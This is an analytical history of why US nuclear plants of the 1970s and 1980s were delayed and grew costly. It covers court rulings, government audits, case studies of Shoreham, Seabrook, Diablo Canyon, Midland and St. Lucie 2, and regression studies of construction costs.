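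Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay, brought the most disruptive lawsuit of the period. They challenged the procedures that the AEC had adopted in December 1970 to comply with the National Environmental Policy Act, but did not ask the court to reject any reactor. The procedures required the utility and the AEC's staff each to report on a plant's environmental effects. The opponents accepted that requirement but objected to four rules that limited what the AEC had to do with the reports. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected all four rules on 23 July 1971 in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*.

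| The AEC's rule | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Hearing boards ignored environmental effects unless a party or the staff raised them | The AEC must weigh them itself, since there will not always be an intervenor with the knowledge and money to object |
| Nobody could raise non-radiological environmental issues at hearings announced before 4 March 1971 | The act had taken effect 14 months earlier and allowed no such period of grace |
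| Boards accepted another agency's certificate that a plant met its standards, for example on water quality | A certificate shows that damage is below a limit, but the plant's benefits may still not outweigh that damage |
| If a plant already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changes until the operating licence | By then the plant would be complete and changes would be most expensive |

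The AEC had defended its March 1971 date as part of an orderly transition that would avoid power shortages. The D.C. Circuit replied that even an orderly transition had to move faster than "a funeral procession". It said the AEC could still approve any plant after honestly weighing the costs and benefits, and that courts should overturn the result only if it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. But the AEC had to weigh each case individually, including plants that were already partly built. The court did not consider this retroactive, because those plants still needed operating licences.

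The ruling affected nearly everything the AEC was reviewing. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, counted 97 reactors in 65 pending applications, with a combined capacity of 87,000 megawatts. About a third of the reactors were under construction. Ten more were running at reduced output on provisional licences and would need a full review before going to full power.

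The length of the licensing halt is harder to establish. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, reports a 17-month halt ending in May 1972 and attributes it to the ruling. But a halt of that length would have begun at about the start of 1971, half a year before the court decided the case, so at most ten months of it came after the ruling. In early 1971 the AEC was also struggling with bad results from its emergency cooling tests and a growing backlog. In a history of those years, the NRC's historian Samuel Walker writes that the ruling "effectively imposed a licensing moratorium", and he describes an agency already in trouble before the ruling.

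The halt affected new permits and licences much more than construction. The court had urged the AEC to consider stopping construction during the reviews, but the AEC let work continue except for partial suspensions in a few cases, mostly over power lines. In November 1971 it allowed construction to continue at Calvert Cliffs itself, reasoning that further building would do little environmental harm and stopping would be very expensive. The ruling therefore cost the most for owners of plants that were nearly ready to run but could not get an operating licence.

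The environmental reviews soon became faster. The AEC and the engineering firms had first expected them to add two years to a project, but by 1973 the average review for a construction permit took less than ten months, according to AEC figures quoted by Davis. The staff's safety review ran at the same time and usually took longer, so after the first backlog the environmental review seldom delayed a permit.

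Davis treats the ruling as imposed on the industry from outside, which is fair for the utilities. The AEC had more choice, but it spent most of 1970 writing rules that avoided much of its new duty. If it had started full reviews then, it would still have had a great deal of extra work, but it would not have had to reconsider 97 reactors at once.

### Vermont Yankee and the limits on courts

A second court ruling stopped licensing in 1976. The AEC had decided to address the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and storing radioactive waste in a single rule for all reactors. At the February 1973 hearing on the rule, it took written and oral statements but did not allow discovery or cross-examination. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that this denied opponents a real chance to test the AEC's evidence. In July 1976 the D.C. Circuit agreed and struck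 down the rule. The NRC then issued no construction permits or full-power licences until 5 November.

On the same day the court also sent back the construction permit for Midland. It held that the AEC should have considered energy conservation as an alternative to the plant, and that the safety committee should have explained some of its concerns in terms a layman could follow.

The Supreme Court reversed both decisions 7–0 in April 1978. Rehnquist held that Congress had set the procedures for making rules in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency may add to those procedures, but courts may not order it to, except in extremely rare circumstances. He reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards that an agency should have allowed cross-examination, agencies would hold a full trial over every rule to protect themselves. He also thought that a court should judge whether the evidence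 supports a rule, which does not depend on how closely the hearing resembled a trial.

Rehnquist said in the Midland case that intervenors had to explain their objections well enough for the agency to respond. The coalition had raised conservation in general terms, before the oil shortages of 1973 made it a common subject in government, and had then declined to present evidence. He wrote that cancelling a permit after years of review because one report referred to problems discussed in other public reports bordered "on the Kafkaesque". He said that Congress and the states should decide whether the country should have nuclear power at all.

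Judicial review continued after the decision. The lower court still had to decide whether the evidence supported the waste rule, and a case summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records the rule's return to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1983. *Vermont Yankee* also came too late to affect the boom, since utilities placed their last orders the year it was decided. The Vermont plant had started up in 1972 and ran throughout the dispute, so a lawsuit could last for years without keeping a reactor idle.

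### What the audits found

In March 1979, the month of the Three Mile Island accident, the Congressional Budget Office published the broadest official study of delay, *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979). Ehrlich used NRC records to compare target dates with actual or revised ones. Where the records were unclear, he telephoned the utility or the NRC to ask what had caused the delay.

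His first sample was 24 projects that received construction permits between the mid-1970s and the end of 1977. On average, the permits took ten months longer than the NRC's target of 21 months. By far the most common reason for delay was disputes about safety or the site, especially about emergency cooling, containment and earthquake faults. Public participation delayed six of the 24 projects.

Ehrlich estimates that public participation delayed projects by about six months on average, but it is unclear which projects the average covers. His summary applies it to all 24. If it covers only the six he lists as delayed, the overall average is a month and a half. The overall average could still be six months if it includes informal negotiations with opponents, which he says often settled matters before a hearing. He also warns that this delay overlaps with the time spent on safety disputes, because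 an intervenor's questions could lengthen the staff's review.

The second sample was 84 reactors under construction in August 1977. Ehrlich measured how far each utility had moved the date for loading fuel since receiving its permit.

| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of all delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
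| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 | 18% |
| Unknown (mostly before 1974) | 2.3 | 9% |
| Labour | 1.0 | 4% |
| Materials | 1.0 | 4% |

The NRC accounted for no more than two of the five months in the third row. Court decisions and state votes caused the other three, so even if opponents of nuclear power were behind every decision and vote, they would have caused about 11 percent of the delay during construction.

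*Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes*, a General Accounting Office report (Keller 1977), allows a more direct comparison. Among applications that the regulator accepted between 1971 and 1975, the 17 that were unopposed at the hearing took an average of 24 months, while the 24 that were contested took 29 months. The five-month difference is close to Ehrlich's six. It probably overstates how much the hearings delayed reactors, since people are more likely to fight a plant on a doubtful site, which would need a longer review anyway.

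These numbers are hard to reconcile with some claims made at the time. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* said that a plant took 12 to 15 years and that the regulatory process accounted for the "overwhelming majority" of that time. The GAO's *The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill* (1978) gave a total of 10 to 12 years, with about four for licensing and more than six for construction. The NRC, which had its own reputation to protect, told Keller that its reviews held up a project for only about three years out of ten.

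Both audits have a gap that matters more than any of these differences. The reactors in Ehrlich's second sample were on average 27 percent complete, so most had not yet had their operating licence hearings. He judged from earlier plants that these hearings were rarely a major source of delay, but he wrote before Three Mile Island and the later fights over finished plants such as Shoreham and Seabrook.

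His method also measures delay only against the planned schedule. If a utility expected trouble, allowed eight years for construction instead of the five it would once have allowed, and finished on time, it would show no delay. Average construction times had grown from about five years to seven and a half, and some of that increase was already in the plans. The audits are therefore a fair guide to why schedules slipped in the mid-1970s, but a poorer guide to why schedules had become so long.

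### What a month of delay costs

Suppose that a utility has spent $3 billion on a reactor and pays 10 percent a year to its lenders and shareholders for the use of that money. The carrying cost is $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. If the reactor is finished but cannot start, the utility pays this and gets no electricity in return. Much depends on when the hearing ends:

| The hearing ends | Months the finished plant stands idle | Carrying cost |
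|---|---|---|
| A year before construction does | 0 | None |
| In the same month | 0 | None |
| Three months later | 3 | $75 million |
| A year later | 12 | $300 million |

A long and bitter hearing can thus cost almost nothing in delay, while a short one at the wrong moment can be very expensive. People who multiply the length of a hearing by $25 million a month are assuming that the plant was ready on the day the hearing began. (The calculation leaves out lawyers, idle staff and the cost of replacement electricity. It also leaves out any changes that the board orders, which can be expensive even if the hearing finishes early.)

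Ehrlich estimated the cost of a month's delay at each stage for a large reactor due to open in 1987:

| | Before the construction permit | During construction |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on money already spent | $0.3 million | $5.4 million |
| Inflation in building costs | $6.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Replacement electricity | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $8.9 million | $10.6 million |

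The two totals look similar only because they include inflation, which adds nothing to the real cost if building costs rise in step with other prices. Without inflation, a month's delay costs about $2.8 million before the permit and about $7.9 million during construction.

In the $3 billion example, a hearing would have to keep the finished plant idle for more than seven years to double its cost, even with compound interest. This is consistent with the Office of Technology Assessment's arithmetic on delay. Ehrlich calculated that cutting 18 months from licensing would reduce a reactor's capital cost by about 9 percent. By the same proportion, the six months he attributes to public participation would account for about 3 percent. Costs rose far more for utilities that waited years for a licence at the end of construction, but the audits do not suggest that these utilities were typical.

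### Effects that a calendar does not record

Intervenors could raise costs without causing delay. Rehnquist worried about agencies holding trials to protect themselves, and Ehrlich described something similar on the licensing boards, whose members hesitated to exclude weak topics because a court might later overturn their decision. Utilities and staff who expected cross-examination also had reason to document every judgement. Neither audit estimated the cost of this work.

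Opposition probably had a larger effect through the safety rules. If an intervenor at one plant persuaded the staff that a system was unreliable, the staff could require improvements at every similar plant. Ehrlich would have classified the resulting delay as a safety issue, not as public participation. This is the best reason to think that his figures understate the influence of intervenors. The word "delay" is also least fair to them in such cases, since the staff had to agree that the problem was real.

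Opponents might also have delayed reactors by making investors wary. Ehrlich found that very long delays from government decisions were rare but did happen. Of six recently started reactors he examined closely, five had none and one had lost 46 months to a state referendum. A lender might well charge more for that risk. But New York's utility regulator found no difference in securities prices between utilities that used nuclear fuel and those that used coal. The timing of postponements also suggests that an ordinary credit shortage was the cause. Utilities postponed at least 19 reactors for financial reasons between September and November 1974, when money was tight for everyone.

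State politics had a clearer effect. Keller counted 23 states that had passed laws since 1970 requiring their own review before construction, and six recent cases in which state requirements, rather than the NRC's, had prevented an earlier start. New York's review took two years or more and could not begin until a utility had chosen a site and a specific plant. In 1976 Missouri voters prohibited utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and Union Electric postponed its two Callaway reactors because it could no longer finance them on schedule. None of this required an intervenor to win a hearing, although years of public argument at hearings may have helped turn voters against the plants. Walker thinks the AEC itself caused much of that opposition by putting the industry's growth ahead of unresolved safety questions.

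### Did the hearings find real defects?

Intervenors replied that the time was well spent because they found problems that the regulator had missed or played down. When a Louisiana utility argued in 1974 that intervenors in general had nothing to contribute, the AEC's own appeal board said that this had "no foundation in fact". According to the board, intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that licensing boards later examined. It added that not every intervenor was equipped to help, and that licensing boards could already dismiss worthless contentions. Ehrlich gives two examples of problems common to many reactors that intervenors raised first: the reliability of emergency cooling, and the tendency of some fuel to shrink inside its metal tubes.

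In the first example, the intervenors contributed more by making it hard for the AEC to settle the problem quietly than by discovering it. The AEC's advisory committee had warned about core melting in 1966, and the AEC itself ran the tests that caused the alarm in 1970 and 1971. But according to the NRC's short history, the AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

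The advisory committee also deserves credit for some of what people attribute to hearings. At Diablo Canyon in California, it repeatedly made the utility and the NRC reconsider their assumptions about earthquakes. A regulator with independent experts may find many defects without hearings, but plants in the 1970s were reviewed by both experts and outsiders, and nobody tested the same plants under a system with only one of them.

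None of this shows that a hearing just before start-up was a sensible time to look for defects. Ehrlich favoured letting the public take part in planning a reactor before the utility had fixed the design, because changes are cheap at that stage. Utilities feared this would give their opponents an early start. Ehrlich thought the Carter administration's proposal to limit trial-type hearings would save at most a few months per reactor, and that lawsuits over the new limits might cancel out even that saving.

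## Histories of individual plants: Shoreham, Seabrook, Diablo Canyon, Midland and St. Lucie 2

Shoreham, Seabrook, Diablo Canyon and Midland still lacked operating licences when the government audits of delay ended in 1979, and much of what went wrong at them happened later. Critics of regulation often cite the first three as reactors that opponents delayed or destroyed. Midland is better known as a construction failure. St. Lucie 2, in Florida, was subject to the same federal rules and started up about six years after receiving its construction permit.

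| Plant | First estimate | Final cost | Construction permit | Construction finished | Full-power licence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham, New York | $65–75 million (1966) | About $6 billion | April 1973 | 1984 | April 1989 | Closed in 1989 without commercial operation |
| Seabrook, New Hampshire | $973 million for two reactors (1972) | About $6.5 billion for one | July 1976 | 1986 | March 1990 | One reactor in service since August 1990 |
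| Diablo Canyon, California (two reactors) | About $320 million | About $5.8 billion | April 1968 and December 1970 | 1981 for the first, then repairs | November 1984 and August 1985 | Both in service |
| Midland, Michigan (two reactors) | About $270 million (1967) | About $4 billion when abandoned | December 1972 | Never | None | Abandoned in July 1984 |
| St. Lucie 2, Florida | Not in its builder's account | $1.42 billion | Mid-1977 | April 1983 | June 1983 | In service since August 1983 |

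The final costs include interest, and general prices roughly tripled between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. Even after allowing for that inflation, Diablo Canyon cost five or six times its first estimate.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced Shoreham in 1966 as a 540-megawatt plant that would open in 1973. It soon decided to build a reactor of about 820 megawatts, which meant revising the design. From 1970 a residents' organisation, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, fought the construction permit in one of the longest hearings up to then. The AEC issued the permit in April 1973, nearly five years after LILCO applied. During that period the AEC was also redoing its environmental reviews after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, so opponents do not account for all of the time.

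Construction took another eleven years, and for most of that time the problems were in construction and design. In 1975 General Electric, which supplied the reactor, reported that steam rushing into the containment's water pool during an accident would strain the structure more than its designers had assumed. Owners of that model had to strengthen the containment. Labour productivity was poor, and the NRC ordered further changes after the Three Mile Island accident. In August 1983 the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during a test, and LILCO had to show that its backup power was reliable before it could get a licence.

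New York's utility regulator later refused to let LILCO charge its customers for about $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost, which it attributed to mismanagement. LILCO blamed changing federal requirements. Both could be partly right, since changes cause more trouble on a badly run project, but the $1.4 billion was well under half of what LILCO spent.

The dispute that closed Shoreham was over evacuation, and it began late. From 1980 the NRC required a plan for protecting people within about ten miles of a reactor, and it assumed that local governments would help. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature resolved that the area could not be evacuated safely. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the plant to leave. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO planned to use its own employees instead, but a state court ruled in 1985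 that a company could not take over police powers such as directing traffic.

The NRC allowed tests at up to 5 percent of full power from 1985. In 1987 it changed its rule to let it accept a utility's own plan where governments refused to take part. By then LILCO was running out of money and political support. In February 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in exchange for higher electricity rates. The NRC issued the full-power licence two months later, but LILCO never used it.

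Shoreham was already ten years late and had cost around $3 billion when the county voted, so its refusal cannot explain that spending. The refusal does explain why the plant never sold any electricity, as well as a large part of the later spending, which included interest on the idle plant.

### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire led a group of utilities that planned two reactors on the coast at Seabrook, the first for 1979. By the time it received its permits in July 1976, opponents were already contesting the cooling system, which would draw in seawater through long tunnels and return it warmer, and might harm marine life. A regional official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew his approval of the tunnels late in 1976, and the NRC's appeal board suspended construction early in 1977. Work resumed that summer after the head of the EPA overruled the regional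 official. A court then found fault with the EPA's procedure, and the NRC stopped work again for a few weeks in 1978. Together, the two stoppages lasted about seven months.

Seabrook is more famous for its protests. In the spring of 1977, police arrested 1,414 members of the non-violent Clamshell Alliance for occupying the site. The occupation delayed construction very little, but its political effects are harder to measure. In 1979 New Hampshire barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, so the fairly small company building Seabrook had to borrow more to pay for a very large project.

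By 1984 the Seabrook project was out of control. Derrickson (2011), who took charge that year after building St. Lucie 2, describes its condition in *Direct Testimony of William B. Derrickson*. The completion date slipped and the cost estimate rose every year. More than 10,000 people worked on the plant, and the project staff were spread over four cities as well as the site. He reduced the workforce, moved nearly all of the project staff to Seabrook and drew up a new schedule. A cash shortage stopped construction for some months in 1984, and the owners gave up on the second reactor. Workers loaded fuel into the first in October 1986.

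The full-power licence then took another 41 months, mainly because of emergency planning. Massachusetts begins about two miles from the plant, and six of its towns lay within the ten-mile zone. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for them, saying no plan could protect people on the crowded beaches in summer. As at Shoreham, the utility had to write its own plan and wait for the NRC to change the rule. Public Service Company of New Hampshire filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, more than two years before the NRC issued the licence.

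A 1987 paper attached to Derrickson's testimony puts Seabrook's cost at $4.8 billion. At a 10 percent annual return to investors, carrying that sum would cost $40 million a month, or about $1.6 billion over the 41-month wait. This is close to the gap between $4.8 billion and the usually cited final figure of $6.5 billion. On this rough calculation, the dispute over emergency planning accounted for about a quarter of the final cost, and most of the money had been spent before the dispute started.

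### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) designed Diablo Canyon to withstand an earthquake of magnitude 6.75 from the faults it knew about. In 1971, three years after the first construction permit, two oil-company geologists published evidence of another fault a few miles offshore, now called the Hosgri. Government scientists concluded that it could produce an earthquake of magnitude 7.5, which releases about thirteen times as much energy.

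Much of the plant had been built by the time PG&E and the regulators agreed on what this meant for it. PG&E had to recalculate the forces on buildings, pipes and equipment and then reinforce them. A local organisation, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, disputed the new analysis at the hearings, but a licensing board accepted it in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident then delayed new licences across the country while the NRC revised its requirements.

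In September 1981 the NRC finally issued a licence for low-power testing at Diablo Canyon, while police arrested about 1,900 people for blockading the gates. Within days PG&E discovered a mistake in its earthquake calculations. The plant's two reactors were roughly mirror images, and engineers had used a diagram of one to work out the forces on pipe supports in the other, so some of the reinforcement was in the wrong place. The NRC suspended the licence in November. Independent reviewers found more errors, and PG&E spent more than two years checking and correcting the work.

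Congress, by then worried about construction quality, asked the NRC to find out why some projects had gone so badly. The agency's 1984 report, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, by Altman, Ankrum and Brach, examined Diablo Canyon among other plants. It concluded that PG&E had built the plant well but had failed to control its design documents during a period of extensive changes. The NRC was also at fault, because it had few inspectors qualified to review design work and had assumed that engineers needed less oversight than construction workers.

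The fault led to the redesign, which created the conditions for the error. Opponents delayed the plant less than the size of the protests suggests. Their clearest success was in 1984, when a federal appeals court kept the first reactor from full power for about ten weeks. But they had also helped keep the earthquake question open during the 1970s, when PG&E wanted to settle it with less reinforcement.

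People still disagree about whether PG&E should have found the fault. The company could say that it met the standards of 1968 and that the evidence came later. Its critics could reply that it chose a site on an earthquake-prone coast without surveying the seabed. In the later dispute over electricity rates, California's consumer advocates blamed bad management for most of the plant's cost. PG&E denied this, and the two sides settled in 1988.

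### Midland

Consumers Power planned two reactors at Midland, next to a Dow Chemical works that would buy some of their steam. Soil problems, rather than the long permit hearing or the appeals that reached the Supreme Court, stopped the company from building. In 1978 engineers noticed that the building for the emergency diesel generators had already sunk further than they had expected it to in forty years. That building and parts of other safety buildings stood on soil that contractors had placed and failed to compact properly.

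An office building on the same site had settled the year before, but the builders had treated it as a local problem. The repairs were slow and expensive. Workers piled sand around and inside the generator building to compress the soil beneath it, and they planned to dig under other finished structures to give them new foundations. The NRC wanted to approve this work in advance, and intervenors questioned it at another long series of hearings. Meanwhile, more quality problems appeared, and at the end of 1982 the company halted most of the safety-related construction.

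In 1982, NRC staff attributed the recurring problems at Midland to Consumers relying too much on Bechtel, the firm that designed and built the plant, and failing to look for the causes of individual faults or check whether the same faults existed elsewhere. Altman and colleagues add that Consumers had few people who knew how to manage construction. Bechtel had been firmly in charge of building the utility's two working reactors, but at Midland Consumers took a larger part in management, partly because the NRC pressed it to.

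Dow pulled out of the Midland project in 1983. Consumers Power abandoned the reactors in July 1984, when they were about 85 percent complete. The immediate cause was its failure to find the money to finish them, but lenders had good reason to doubt a project whose buildings were sinking. The company and its partners later converted the site to burn natural gas.

The badly compacted soil at Midland is hard to blame on safety rules, but regulation did affect how long the repairs took, and a less demanding regulator might have accepted a cheaper remedy. The NRC might also have saved money by acting sooner. In those years its inspectors visited construction sites only occasionally, and it was slower to penalise faults at unfinished plants because a reactor without fuel poses no danger to the public.

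### Why St. Lucie 2 was quicker

Florida Power & Light (FPL) brought St. Lucie 2 into commercial operation only about two months late, despite several setbacks. It started work in June 1976 under a limited authorisation, but four months later a federal court stopped it because the NRC had compared the site with a hypothetical alternative instead of real ones. FPL got its full permit in mid-1977 and poured the first concrete for the reactor building that July. In September 1979 Hurricane David knocked a 150-ton construction derrick onto a half-built building, and FPL expected the repairs to take thirteen weeks. The NRC also issued nearly a thousand new requirements during construction, by Derrickson's count.

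Derrickson managed the project and has since worked as a consultant and expert witness for utilities, so he has an interest in crediting good management. Altman and colleagues, who visited the plant for the NRC, largely agree with him, but the NRC also had an interest in that explanation because the alternative was to blame its own rules. Still, both accounts describe several of the same specific things that FPL did and the troubled projects mostly did not.

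The most important step at St. Lucie 2 was to finish most of the design before building. The plant closely resembled St. Lucie 1, which FPL and its engineering firm, Ebasco, had completed in 1976. When the permit arrived, the engineers had done about three-quarters of the design as it then stood, and suppliers had delivered 40 percent of the specially engineered materials. The team had also reviewed about a thousand changes made at the first reactor and included some 350 of them in the second from the start.

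Derrickson says the court's stoppage added $60 million to the cost, but it proved useful. Altman and colleagues point out that it gave FPL nine months to plan the work and order materials. A delay at that stage can pay for itself if it prevents rework later, unlike the delays to the finished plants at Shoreham and Seabrook.

The same people then moved from one reactor to the next. Supervisors from FPL and Ebasco worked in a single organisation on the site, and FPL made the main decisions. Pipe hangers were due eighteen months before crews needed them, so the supports could usually go up before the pipes. The test staff arrived almost three years before the planned fuel-loading date and took over equipment in 488 small packages instead of waiting for whole systems. This gave them time to find faults while construction crews were still there to fix them.

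FPL also handled the regulator differently. In 1980 the NRC predicted that the plant would not be ready for fuel until December 1983 and scheduled its review to match. If FPL had accepted that forecast, the review would have finished too late for the plant to load fuel any earlier. FPL persuaded the NRC to work to the company's earlier date. It had already checked the design against the NRC's published review criteria, and it opened an office near the agency's headquarters to answer the agency's questions. The review of the plant's final safety report took nine months, compared with 19 to 21 months for reviews before Three Mile Island.

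From this, Altman and colleagues suggest that poor management did much more than the regulatory process to cause the delays at other plants. The comparison with Midland and Diablo Canyon is not entirely fair, however. Their owners had started years earlier and had to apply the rules of the 1970s to older designs, while FPL knew many of those rules before it poured concrete. Seabrook is a better match, because its permit came only a year before St. Lucie 2's. The 1987 paper gives figures for both:

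| | St. Lucie 2 | Seabrook 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 802 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Craft labour | 16 million hours | 35 million hours |
| Labour per megawatt | About 20,000 hours | About 30,000 hours |
| Cost | $1.42 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Cost per megawatt | About $1.8 million | About $4.2 million |

Seabrook needed about half as much labour again for each megawatt, but it cost more than twice as much. Extra hours of craft work on the site therefore explain only part of the difference. The rest would include interest, engineering and the large staff that Derrickson found there. (Some of Seabrook's total probably paid for facilities that both of its planned reactors would have shared.)

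St. Lucie 2 was well managed, but it was still as elaborate as other plants of its period. It contains about four million feet of electrical cable, or 5,000 feet per megawatt, which was average for its time and far more than a 1971 design needed. FPL installed the additional equipment efficiently but still had to buy it. Derrickson himself complains that the stream of new requirements made it very difficult to finish the design. He compares the final cost with that of other plants rather than with an original budget, so his account is much better evidence about time than about money.

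### How typical were these plants?

The order of events at a plant rules out some explanations of what happened there. Suffolk County, for example, did not make Shoreham a multibillion-dollar plant, because Shoreham already was one when the county turned against it. But these five plants are well known because they were extreme, so they are a poor guide to how often a county legislature or bad soil delayed a plant by years.

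Altman and colleagues had the same difficulty. They used studies of four of the five projects that had alarmed Congress, but of only three of about sixty others. Spencer Bush, a former member of the NRC's advisory committee who reviewed their draft, wanted Diablo Canyon taken out of the bad group because he doubted that any working plant of its age could survive such close inspection "unscathed". The good group was just as doubtful, since one of its three plants, Vogtle in Georgia, was still unfinished and went on to cost many times its first estimate.

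Some evidence suggests that the notorious plants once had fairly ordinary schedules and became unusual mainly because of what happened later. In June 1982 the NRC listed the expected time from the start of construction to fuel loading for 29 reactors, and Derrickson reproduces the list. The average was 113 months. Shoreham and one of the Midland reactors were slightly slower, at 124 months each, while Seabrook was faster, at 99. St. Lucie 2, the successful plant, had the shortest time, at 71 months.

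The histories also cannot show what would have happened under different rules. Many of the delays had more than one cause, and the table below gives the most direct one.

| Plant and delay | Most direct cause | Is this disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoreham: switch to a larger reactor, late 1960s | Builder | No |
| Shoreham: permit hearing, 1970–73 | Opponents | Yes. The AEC was redoing its environmental reviews at the same time |
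| Shoreham: slow construction, 1973–83 | Builder | Yes. LILCO blamed new rules |
| Shoreham: broken diesel generator, 1983 | Builder (its supplier) | No |
| Shoreham: no agreed evacuation plan, 1983–89 | Opponents, through local and state government | Yes. They could block the plant only because of the 1980 rule |
| Seabrook: cooling-water stoppages, 1977 and 1978 | Opponents | Yes. Federal officials also reversed one another's decisions |
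| Seabrook: yearly slippage to 1984 | Builder | Yes. New rules and shortage of money contributed |
| Seabrook: construction halt, 1984 | Finance | Yes. The 1979 state law and the builder's overruns had both weakened the owner |
| Seabrook: emergency planning, 1986–90 | Opponents, through state government | Yes, for the same reason as at Shoreham |
| Diablo Canyon: reinforcement for the offshore fault, 1970s | Builder | Yes. PG&E could not have known of the published evidence in 1968 |
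| Diablo Canyon: wait after Three Mile Island, 1979–81 | New rules | Partly. The earthquake dispute was also unfinished |
| Diablo Canyon: design errors, 1981–84 | Builder | Partly. Late design changes made errors more likely |
| Diablo Canyon: court order, 1984 | Opponents | No |
| Midland: sinking buildings, from 1978 | Builder | Only over how long the NRC's reviews prolonged the repairs |
| Midland: abandonment, 1984 | Finance | Yes. Construction failures had made the project hard to finance |
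| St. Lucie 2: court stoppage, 1976–77 | Opponents | Yes. The NRC had not studied real alternative sites |
| St. Lucie 2: hurricane damage, 1979 | None of the four | No |

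## Statistical studies of American plant costs

Shoreham and Diablo Canyon were extreme cases. To find out what happened at ordinary plants, researchers collected the costs of several dozen reactors and looked for what the expensive ones had in common. Their studies measure the size of the cost increase fairly well but are much weaker at identifying its causes, because most of them changed at the same time.

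### How much costs and lead times rose

The most detailed figures are in the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986). It covers 75 reactors that began construction between 1966 and 1977 and were due to enter service by the end of 1986. The agency used the utilities' own figures for spending in each year of construction, which earlier researchers had estimated from a standard curve. It then removed financing charges and converted the rest to 1982 prices. It measured lead time from the start of site preparation to commercial operation.

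| Construction began | Reactors | Overnight cost per kilowatt: first estimate | Final | Lead time in months: first estimate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

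The average overnight cost nearly quadrupled between the reactors begun in 1966–67 and those begun eight years later, a rise of about 18 percent a year after inflation. Lead times grew by 45 percent but stopped growing with the reactors begun in 1970–71. The improvement in the last row probably results from the cut-off date. A reactor begun late in 1976 could enter the sample only if its owner expected to finish it within about ten years, so Seabrook, for example, is missing.

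Utilities did not foresee most of the increase. Over those eight years their first estimates rose by about $320 per kilowatt, while final costs rose by about $1,720, so most of the extra cost appeared after construction had started. This fits the complaint that regulators imposed new rules on half-built plants, but it also fits rework and optimistic estimating. Even when plants were 90 percent complete, their owners' estimates were about 20 percent too low on average.

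Shoreham was the most expensive of the 75, at $3,792 per kilowatt. St. Lucie 2 was built unusually quickly but was not unusually cheap. At $1,740 per kilowatt, it cost more than 53 of the others, and somewhat more than Commonwealth Edison's two Byron reactors in Illinois, whose construction began about a year earlier.

### Plants under construction in 1979

About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Pielke reports that the median overnight cost of these reactors was 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. Because overnight cost excludes interest, Pielke takes the higher cost as a sign of physical rework and redesign. Other researchers have criticised the dataset behind these figures.

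The Energy Information Administration's list gives a similar result. The median was about $810 per kilowatt for reactors that entered service before the accident and about $1,830 for the rest, or 2.2 times as much. But seven of the later reactors were in service by the end of 1981, so their construction must have been well advanced when the accident happened. Their median was about $890, hardly more than that of the earlier plants.

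At Salem in New Jersey, North Anna in Virginia and Farley in Alabama, utilities began twin reactors within a few months of each other but finished one before the Three Mile Island accident and the other after it. In each pair, the later reactor cost between 16 and 40 percent less per kilowatt. A second unit normally costs less because the first bears more of the shared expenses, so the difference does not mean that the accident lowered costs. But the pairs show little sign that it greatly raised costs for plants close to completion.

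The large increases came at plants that still had years of work ahead, and most of these had also started later and under stricter rules. To separate the two effects, the agency analysed plants that entered service before and after 1979 separately. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how costs depended on start date, lead time and the plant's other features. The later plants cost roughly what would be expected from their start dates and long lead times. The accident may still have raised costs, because the new requirements that followed it may be one reason the lead times were so long.

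### How the regressions work

These studies use multiple regression, a method that estimates how cost varies with one feature of a plant when the other features stay the same. Simplified, the agency's equation is:

ln(cost per kilowatt) = constant + a × start date + b × ln(size) + c × ln(lead time) + terms for builder, region and site

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With logarithms on both sides, c is the percentage change in cost that goes with a 1 percent change in lead time. The computer chooses the values of a, b, c and the other coefficients that fit the actual costs most closely. For 67 reactors due in service by the end of 1985, the equation accounts for 83 percent of the variation and gives these results:

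| Difference between two otherwise similar reactors | Difference in overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Construction began a year later | 9% higher |
| Lead time 10 percent longer | 12% higher |
| Capacity 10 percent larger | 5% lower |
| First or only reactor on its site | 41% higher |
| In the South, compared with the Northeast or Midwest | 10% lower |
| Utility managed the construction itself | About 35% lower |

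No term in the equation measures regulation directly. The agency tried using a weighted count of regulations and the total capacity of the nuclear industry as substitutes, but neither predicted costs better than the date construction started. It therefore used that date to represent the rules in force at the time. The date also represents everything else that changed steadily over the period, including the industry's growing experience.

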